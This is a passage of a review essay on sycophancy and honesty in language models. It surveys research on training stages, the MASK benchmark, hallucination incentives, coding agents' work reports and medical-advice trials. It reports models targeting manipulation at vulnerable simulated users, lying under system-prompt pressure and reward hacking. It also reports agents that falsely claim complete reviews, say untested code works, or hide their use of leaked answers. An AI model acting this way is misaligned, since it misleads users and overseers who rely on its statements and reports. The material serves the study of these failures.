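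Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested a much larger sample of 741 saved model versions from 30 lines of development, 504 of them from partway through pretraining. They showed each model a short moral story, followed by an assistant reply they had written that gave a verdict on it. A user then disagreed, and Huang and Cai measured how much more often the model changed the verdict than it did after a neutral remark.

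In most model lines, this yielding appeared before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, the excess rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers added instruction-like data late in pretraining. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raised it from 10 to 27 points. The excess typically changed by about 11 points between the base and released models, rising in some lines and falling in others.

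Post-training determined which questions a model yielded on. After allowing for how models behave without pressure, using the version of Tülu 3 8B that had just finished preference training to predict where the released model would yield removed 85 per cent of the remaining error. Using a different model built from the same base removed only 19 per cent. In one story, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When a user disagreed with the model's verdict on this story, Hermes-3's chance of changing it rose from 12 to 94 per cent, while that of Meta's own assistant, built from the same base, rose only from 49 to 60 per cent. Two models with similar average scores can therefore need separate checks.

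### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model versions from five lines on multiple-choice questions. When the question included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model already shifted towards B, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When the model had already answered and the user objected without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained version, from the SFT stage onwards, gave in more often than its base model.

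Yao and colleagues also show how a model can look more resistant to users' claims than it is. An answer changes only if the user's influence exceeds the original answer's lead over the alternative. Post-training made that lead about two to twenty times larger, so the released models changed fewer answers in the single-message test even though the user's claim influenced them at least as much. A larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

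The strength of the pressure also matters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that preference training raised OLMo 3 7B's rate of abandoning correct answers from 12 to 32 per cent, whereas Yang and colleagues recorded a rise of only 3.3 percentage points in the same model. Blank and colleagues used one short challenge, such as "Are you sure?". Yang and colleagues used up to four rebuttals, some with supporting arguments and citations. Under that pressure the model already gave way 60 per cent of the time before preference training, which may have left little room to detect a change in how it handles mild doubt.

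Blank and colleagues also found a cause unrelated to people liking flattery. In about half of OLMo 3's preference data, the preferred replies came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a tiny one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give way under challenge. Almost none of the data showed a user disputing an answer, yet training taught OLMo to favour whatever distinguished the large model from the small one, including its tendency to give way. When Blank and colleagues swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on those pairs, the rate at which OLMo gave way fell to 0.6 per cent.

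The main remaining conflict is over base models. Yao and colleagues found that they largely keep their answers when challenged, but Huang and Cai found that many change theirs, even when the challenge offers no argument. One likely reason is that Huang and Cai wrote the first answer themselves, and a model may abandon a supplied answer more readily than one it would have chosen.

The training formula helps reconcile the other findings. Pretraining and SFT set the initial probability of a sycophantic reply, and preference training multiplies its odds by a factor that raises or lowers them. Preference training that leaves the average sycophancy score unchanged under one reward could raise it sharply under another, as the experiment with swapped labels shows. So Yang and colleagues can be right that SFT establishes most of the sycophancy in their three models, even though a change of reward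 was enough to make GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. These experiments mostly used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat them on GPT-4o's intermediate versions.

### Better learners and flawed rewards

The formula describes the result of perfect training and has no term for the model's ability. A real model falls short of that result, but a more capable one should get closer to it, including where the reward is wrong. Suppose half of all users reward praise for weak poems and the other half punish it. A model that can't tell the two groups apart gains nothing from flattery on average, while one that can will flatter the first group and be frank with the second.

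Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated users' ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who sampled typical conversations could easily have missed the manipulation.

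Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provide the most direct evidence about capability in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They built four training environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' size, training time, control over their actions and quality of observation. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the real goal, and in some cases their behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern within a single training run, where a flawed reward tracks quality well at first but stops doing so as the model finds unusual outputs that score highly.

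Skill in writing can have the same effect. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 4,096 sycophantic replies to each of a set of difficult misconceptions, then used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best. About 75 per cent of the chosen replies endorsed the misconception, compared with about 25 per cent when a perfect judge chose. Among Blank and colleagues' candidate teachers, the larger models also tended to give way more, although the models also differed in training.

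Other evidence suggests the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents visible tests to work towards, then used hidden tests to check whether the software did its job. Strong and weak models did almost equally well on the visible tests. All did worse on the hidden tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less. Shapira and colleagues' analysis also implies that if a model is confident of the facts, and so almost never agrees with false claims before preference training, the training has little agreement to amplify.

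Greater capability seems to help only if good work can earn as much reward as the shortcut. A better coding agent can pass the visible tests by writing sound software, so it has less need for tricks. But if poets give praise a thumbs-up and accurate criticism a thumbs-down, a model that is better at judging poetry still earns more reward by praising. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal also rated one reply at a time, so training could not account for a poet's regret a week later unless another reward covered the whole conversation.

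## Accuracy and honesty measured separately

A model that overpraises a weak poem may have judged it correctly. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra recognised when research questions were unstudied but seldom told users so plainly. Researchers can't distinguish this fault from ignorance just by comparing answers with facts. They first have to find out what the model treats as true when nobody is pressing it, then check whether it says the same when someone wants a different answer.

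### Belief, statement and fact

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately using 1,500 examples, 1,000 of which are published. Each example contains a proposition with a known answer, neutral questions about it, and a pressure prompt, which is a realistic request that gives the model a reason to assert something false. The model might have to write a press statement, continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or stand by a false statement it made earlier. The prompts offer no new evidence, because that could change what the model treats as true, and they avoid obvious fiction.

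A belief, in this test, is an answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions. A model judge converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. If B is the belief, S the statement under pressure and T the truth, the model is

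accurate if B = T

honest if S = B

One proposition is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The true rate was 11.4 per cent. Suppose the pressure prompt asks for a speech by a politician who wants to boast that poverty has almost disappeared.

| Belief when asked neutrally | Statement in the speech | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Accurate | Honest |
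| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Accurate | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Inaccurate | Honest |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Inaccurate | Lie |

The last outcome is unlikely here because the politician wants the opposite claim, but it could happen if a charity asked for a speech about widespread poverty. The model would then say something true and still count as lying, because it contradicted its own belief. A model doesn't count as lying if it dodges the question, or if it answers the neutral questions inconsistently and so has no belief to contradict.

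The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdict in 86.4 per cent of cases. They also questioned GPT-4o about its statements afterwards, outside its assigned role. Its admissions and denials matched the verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time.

### Larger models knew more but were no more honest

Across 27 models from five families, accuracy rose and honesty fell as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) increased. The Spearman correlations with compute, calculated from rankings instead of raw scores, were 0.873 for accuracy and −0.599 for honesty. The newest models tested came out in early 2025, so these figures describe an earlier generation of models.

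The honesty score is 100 per cent minus the percentage of examples on which the model lies, so it favours models that know little. The last column of the table excludes examples in which the model dodged the question or had no consistent belief.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lie | Neither | Lies as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |
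| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 24.7% | 44.9% | 30.4% | 65% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |

The tiny Llama model has an honesty score of 86.9 per cent, the highest of any model tested, although it answered only about one prompt in seven honestly. When evasive answers are excluded, as a reader proposed in an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, the large Llama still lied more often than the small one, but the gap shrinks from 32 points to 16.

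The negative correlation between honesty and compute also weakened when Ren, Agarwal and colleagues excluded examples without a consistent belief. With those examples excluded, it disappeared when they ran each prompt ten times and counted a single lie as a failure. So in a post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, they said they were confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it declines. The three larger models in the table had broadly similar accuracy but lied at very different rates, which suggests that each developer's training mattered a great deal.

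The choice of prompts may also have affected the ranking. Scale Labs, which helped build the benchmark, says contributors wrote the prompts adversarially against a list of 2024 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini. Those models may look worse than models the prompts didn't target.

A more basic objection is that the benchmark measures acting. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that more capable models may be better at taking on whatever role a prompt implies. This is persuasive when the person who requests a false speech is also the one who reads it. It is less persuasive when a company's hidden instructions lead a model to misinform a customer, because the customer doesn't know the model is playing a role. One group of MASK examples tests this case.

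### Claude models in 2026

Anthropic's newer models lie much less on this test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4 per cent for honesty in 2025. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives 89.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 90.3 for Opus 4.6 and 95.4 for Mythos Preview. The older score covers all 1,500 examples and the newer ones cover only the public examples, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of 16 to 22 points. Training on similar prompts might explain some of it, since most of the examples have been public since 2025.

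A more capable model then scored lower on honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that they scored lower on MASK than other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 as the most capable public model when it was released in September.

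The decline came from cases where the system prompt steered the model towards a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. The model's written reasoning identified the claim as false, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the decline. The model went along with the claim because its reasoning judged the request to be low-harm. This fits the objection about acting, but a user would still receive a falsehood that the reasoning had recognised.

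Similar figures for other developers' models are hard to find. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers rarely report responsible-AI benchmark results for their frontier models. Still, the rise and fall in honesty under pressure across one developer's models is enough to show that it doesn't consistently improve with capability.

### Comparing a safety test with general capability

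MASK's comparison with compute is one case of a more general method, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used in *Safetywashing* to check whether tests described as measures of safety were actually measuring capability. The title refers to presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which stops benchmarks with widely spread scores from dominating. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is

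C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is a rescaled benchmark score and each w is its weight. This one number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results. It ran from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Finally, they turned every safety test round so that a higher score meant safer behaviour, and calculated its Spearman correlation with C. For n models without ties, this is

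ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on safety, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8.

A high positive correlation between a test's scores and model capability suggests that the test largely measures capability. A correlation near zero suggests that the test measures something else, but not necessarily that it does so well. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to behave worse. Ren, Basart and colleagues treat any correlation below 0.4 as low, and give 0.815, the correlation between two American college-entrance maths tests, as an example of a high one.

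| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| Calibration, by Brier score | Whether confidence matches results | 0.955 |
| Calibration, by RMS error | Whether confidence matches results | 0.201 |

The two calibration results are correlations with accuracy on one large benchmark, not with C, and they show how much the correlation depends on the formula used to measure calibration. A well-calibrated model is right on, for example, 70 per cent of the questions where it is 70 per cent confident. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, while another is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their root-mean-square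 (RMS) calibration error is zero. The Brier score, where lower is better, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. On yes-or-no questions, the first model scores 0.24 and the second scores 0.09 because the second is more accurate.

Users benefit from fewer misconceptions whatever the test measures. The method matters because it shows which failures faded as models became more capable. In this sample, misconceptions became less common, while sycophancy increased.

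None of these correlations shows that capability caused the change. The stronger models may also have had more preference training, which alone could have made them more sycophantic. Models from one family share data and methods, so the 26 models are fewer than 26 independent cases. Even if they were all independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the sycophancy correlation would run from roughly −0.84 to −0.37.

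Results are also mixed in comparisons that hold more factors constant. Chat models had an RMS calibration error 11.5 per cent higher on average than base models, so post-training seems to have worsened calibration. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the 405-billion-parameter model lied on 28.0 per cent of MASK examples and the 70-billion-parameter model on 43.5 per cent, the reverse of the overall trend.

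### When guessing earns more than admitting doubt

MASK doesn't count a guess as a lie, because a model that is guessing has no consistent belief to contradict. A confident guess can still mislead, and Potts and Sudhof found that users often accept such answers without complaint. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing.

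Part of the problem begins in pretraining. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Post-training could teach a model to avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. They argue that this hasn't happened because of how models are scored.

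If a correct answer earns one point, an error costs c points and "I don't know" earns nothing, the expected score of a guess is

p − (1 − p) × c

where p is the chance of being right. With p at 20 per cent and no penalty for errors, guessing scores 0.2 and abstaining scores 0, so a model should always guess. If an error costs one point, guessing scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and abstaining is better.

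Penalising wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose each knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Without a penalty, the model that always guesses can expect 68 points, and the one that admits ignorance gets 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser's expected score falls to 36, while the other model still gets 60.

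Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error, so that answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 per cent and 9 points for 90 per cent. For 75 per cent the paper gives 2 points, but its formula gives 3.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, though under its marking scheme an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a program checks whether a coding agent's repair passes the tests, so an agent that honestly reports being stuck scores the same as one that submits a bad repair.

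The argument establishes that an incentive exists, but not how strongly real training follows it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested the remedy by giving models some reward for abstaining during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward controlled this trade-off, so developers can choose how cautious a model becomes.

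Some newer tests do penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics without web access, subtracts wrong answers from right ones and scores abstentions as zero. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The newer model's net score of 0.57 was slightly lower, within the margin of error. Its extra answers were therefore right only about half the time, but a test that counted only correct answers would have recorded an improvement.

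### Reviews of files that agents never opened

An agent's report on its own work is easier to check than a belief, because the transcript lists every file it opened and every command it ran. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used this to test 12 models on five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window, and they prompted the agent to say how it had scoped its review. Each model did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

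An agent got credit for reading a file if a single line unique to that file appeared in its tool results. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. In their reports on these incomplete runs, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8 per cent of cases and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5 per cent. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, for a total of 80.4 per cent. The table, calculated from their counts, covers the two families in which they tested for an effect of capability.

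| Model | Opened every file | Misleading, all runs | Misleading, incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 75% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 74% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 56% | 95% |

In a further experiment with these six models, Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often reports of incomplete runs were misleading, in either model family. But Fable 5 and Sol finished the job more often than the other models in their families, so they had fewer incomplete runs to report. Sol's reports were misleading in 56 per cent of all runs and Luna's in 75 per cent, although both models' reports almost always concealed a gap when there was one. Greater capability reduced the harm without making the reports more candid. Similarly, agents required to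 delegate work to subagents covered more files, but 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted that their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their users knew that someone still had to check the rest.

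These rates are probably higher than in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks large and tedious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they designed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They suggest that training rewards the appearance of completion. On an easy task, a model can get that reward by doing the work and reporting it, but on a tedious one, claiming to have finished takes far less effort than finishing.

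They didn't test this explanation, though OpenAI gave a similar one for its model o3. The company attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training o3 on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs. Nobody can say whether such training helped without a version of GPT-5.6 that lacked it for comparison.

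### False reports in real projects

Real coding sessions contain fewer tedious traps, but false reports are common there too. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports, each from a different session, against the agent's records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24 per cent), a count that can include long reports that were otherwise accurate. They didn't count a missing test against an agent unless it had claimed more than its records supported.

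Of 339 claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69.3 per cent had overstated success. In one case, an agent said its repair ensured that database tables would exist before other parts of the program needed them, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The repair had discarded every database instruction because each began with a comment. Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's time.

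Some agents say that code works when they have never run it. *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build and improve other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, all of which claimed completion. Six of the nine concerned newly built agents, and in four of those the building agent said that code worked or had passed a check, although the final version had never run. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

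Anthropic's own figures from training are far lower. It used a classifier that flags only clear contradictions between an agent's final report and what the agent did. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.59 per cent of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's June system card, in which the rate of dishonest code summaries fell from 65.2 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6 per cent for Fable 5. Yet Fable 5 misled users in three-quarters of its incomplete file reviews.

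The figures differ so much partly because they have different denominators. Anthropic's classifier covers all training episodes, including those in which the agent finished the job and had nothing to disclose, and by design it ignores doubtful cases. Smyth and colleagues' 80.4 per cent covers only unfinished reviews and includes failures to mention the gap. The decline from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1 is good evidence that blatant false reports have become rarer on those tasks, but it doesn't show how candid a model is when it has skipped part of the work.

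Another of Anthropic's tests measures this kind of omission. It gives the model a coding task whose solution is already in the project, for instance in a reverted change, and checks whether the model mentions the source in its final message. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1 per cent of the time. Every command may have worked and every sentence of the report may have been true, but the user would wrongly believe the model had solved the problem itself.

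## People who do worse with a model than the model does alone

An accurate and honest model can still leave its user with the wrong answer, because the user has to supply the facts and then decide what to do with the reply. Experiments that replace the user with a script or another model can miss both steps. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested three models with real people in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. When given a medical case directly, the models nearly always named a relevant condition. People who discussed the same cases with those models named one only about a third of the time, less often than people who mostly used a search engine.

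### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Three doctors wrote ten cases that people might face at home, ranging from a common cold to a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know those decisions, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming one condition from the doctors' list was enough for a correct answer.

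Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two cases, which gave 600 answers per group. The researchers also gave the cases and questions directly to each model 600 times.

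| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |

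The groups using a model named a relevant condition in at most 34.5 per cent of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one in roughly 47 per cent of cases. Model users were clearly worse on this measure, although the abstract describes them as "no better than the control group". They identified the right level of care in at most 44.2 per cent of cases, about the same as the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

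The fall from 95 per cent to about a third probably overstates how much accuracy was lost in conversation. A longer list of conditions is more likely to contain a match, and participants listed only 1.33 on average, while the models could list more. The level of care is a fairer comparison because it allows only one answer. On that question, the models alone averaged 56.3 per cent, about 12 points or more above the people using them, though for Llama 3 the difference could have been due to chance.

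### Where the information went missing

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, so roughly 26 points of the loss occurred before the model made a correct suggestion, and at least 34 more occurred between that suggestion and the participant's final answer. Even if every correct final answer came from the model, participants used a correct suggestion at most half of the time.

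To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in answer to a question from the model, and nine never did. One participant with the gallstones case didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

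A doctor would have asked for the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. More recent models also tend not to ask. Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic* (2026) describes a test in which six models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted replies to real patients' messages. Clinicians typically asked when a pain had started or how strong it was, whereas the models tended to go straight to a cause and a treatment.

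Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o and received opposite advice. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that one had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. The second participant left out the detail a doctor would most want to know, that the headache came on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues present the case as inconsistency between very similar messages. Even without that detail, GPT-4o had enough information to consider meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this case, and it could have asked how the headache began.

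Some errors came only from the models. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a participant part of an American phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency line.

Participants also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 per cent of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were on the list, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Rebecca Payne, a family doctor who worked on the trial, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not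 always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis. That is partly the user's lapse, but a person without medical training has little basis for choosing when two out of three suggestions are wrong.

More persuasive advice would not necessarily help. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with a model's help. When the advice came with a citation that supported it, they adopted correct recommendations 77 per cent of the time instead of 34, but resisted incorrect ones only 35 per cent of the time instead of 92. If trained doctors rely this heavily on a citation, patients are unlikely to do better.

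### Exams and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues checked whether testing the models without users would have revealed the problem. They took 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with the results of the people using it. The scores were largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent.

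GPT-4o also played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients did considerably better than people, choosing the right level of care 57.3 per cent of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time. They were also far more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

These results predicted the human ones poorly. In a regression of human scores on simulated ones, a slope of 1 would mean that on cases where simulated patients scored ten points higher, people also scored ten points higher, on average. The slope for the level of care was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the model, with margins of error about as large as the slopes. The slope for naming conditions was zero or slightly negative. A developer who used simulated patients to find the most dangerous cases would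 have learned almost nothing about which cases confused people.

The simulated patients help show where the loss occurred. The score for naming conditions fell from 95 per cent for the models alone to 61 per cent with simulated patients, so putting the case into conversation lowered it even without human users. The rest of the fall occurred only with people. On choosing the level of care, simulated patients did as well as the models alone, so the whole loss on that task occurred with human users. This division is approximate, because GPT-4o may have used its own medical knowledge when simulating patients, despite an instruction not to.

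### Tests on newer models

The models in the trial are now more than two years old. Payne writes that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain, but does not name the studies. The closest comparisons test models without a human user. In *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice*, 16 ChatGPT models each judged 45 written cases ten times. The best, o1-mini, chose correctly between emergency care, ordinary care and self-care 78 per cent of the time. Newer models were no better overall, though the reasoning models had become better at recognising when a patient could safely stay at home.

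Models may even have become less consistent. In a similar experiment in HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, GPT-5 gave both right and wrong answers to identically worded prompts in 42 per cent of cases. Newer models had fewer cases that they always got wrong, so some of this inconsistency replaced consistent failure. Because the models were often too cautious, asking several times and taking the least urgent answer raised accuracy by about four points, but that rule could have been fatal for the participant with the brain haemorrhage.

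These results concern the advice itself, which was already the weaker part of the models' performance alone in 2024. They don't show whether a 2026 model would get more information from a patient or make its main suggestion harder to miss. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit.

### How much of the loss is the user's

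If users' lack of training caused most of the loss, users with medical training should lose much less, and the evidence suggests they do. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model identified the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time and those without 32.4 per cent. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. Medical students know which findings to report and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, but their cases also differed from those in Bean's trial.

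But untrained patients can also supply what a model needs if the model leads the interview. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Ferrera and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE, a system designed to take a patient's history, on people with urgent appointments at an American clinic. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 per cent of cases, and its top three did so in 75 per cent. Supervising clinicians never had to stop any of the 98 conversations for safety, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. The closest figure in Bean's trial is the 69 per cent of conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition. The comparison is loose because AMIE's patients described their own symptoms rather than a written case, and the study had no control group and did not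 measure what patients took away from AMIE's list. Still, the result suggests that users in the earlier trial could have supplied much of what they left out if the model had asked for it.

In a follow-up study of about 27,000 WildChat conversations, Potts and Sudhof examined users' skill with AI rather than medical knowledge. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate each user's fluency on four levels, based on behaviours such as refining a request over several turns or passively accepting the answer. They excluded a viral Midjourney template and a batch of game-chat messages from the main analysis, leaving 20,969 conversations.

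| | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures that were entirely invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Conversations with an entirely invisible failure | 21% | 14% |

The most fluent users encountered far more failures, but they attempted harder tasks and usually reacted when something went wrong. The last row, calculated from the two above it, shows how often a conversation failed and the user gave no sign of noticing, which matters most to a user who wants to avoid being misled. This happened less often to fluent users, despite their harder tasks.

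After adjusting for the task's complexity, the number of turns and the subject, Potts and Sudhof found that more fluent users succeeded more often. This supports the idea that users can reduce the loss, but the adjustment for turns may overstate fluent users' advantage. A novice may write six messages because the first five answers were bad, while a fluent user may write six to polish a good draft. The ratings are also partly circular, since pushing back both raises a user's fluency rating and makes a failure visible. A novice who accepts a wrong answer leaves little trace of it, so the figure of 24 per cent may be too low. But success here means that the judge found no sign of failure at any point, so a fluent user who corrected the model and got what they wanted could still count as a failure.

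The study didn't train anyone, so it doesn't show whether teaching people these habits would help. In the medical trial, one user got a conversation back on track after Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone. Others limited the model by asking closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", and one deliberately withheld symptoms to test its suggestions.

It is therefore hard to blame only one side. The participant with gallstones left out the location of the pain, but either side could have corrected the omission, and only the model had the medical knowledge to notice it.

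### Two models, each with half the picture

Experiments without a lay user can test whether models also perform worse when their partner is just as knowledgeable. Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating about Space*, placed two partners at different positions in the same simulated room. One must answer a question, such as how many shelves the room contains, and can learn what the other sees only by exchanging messages. If each sees two shelves, the answer could be two, three or four, depending on how many of them both partners can see.

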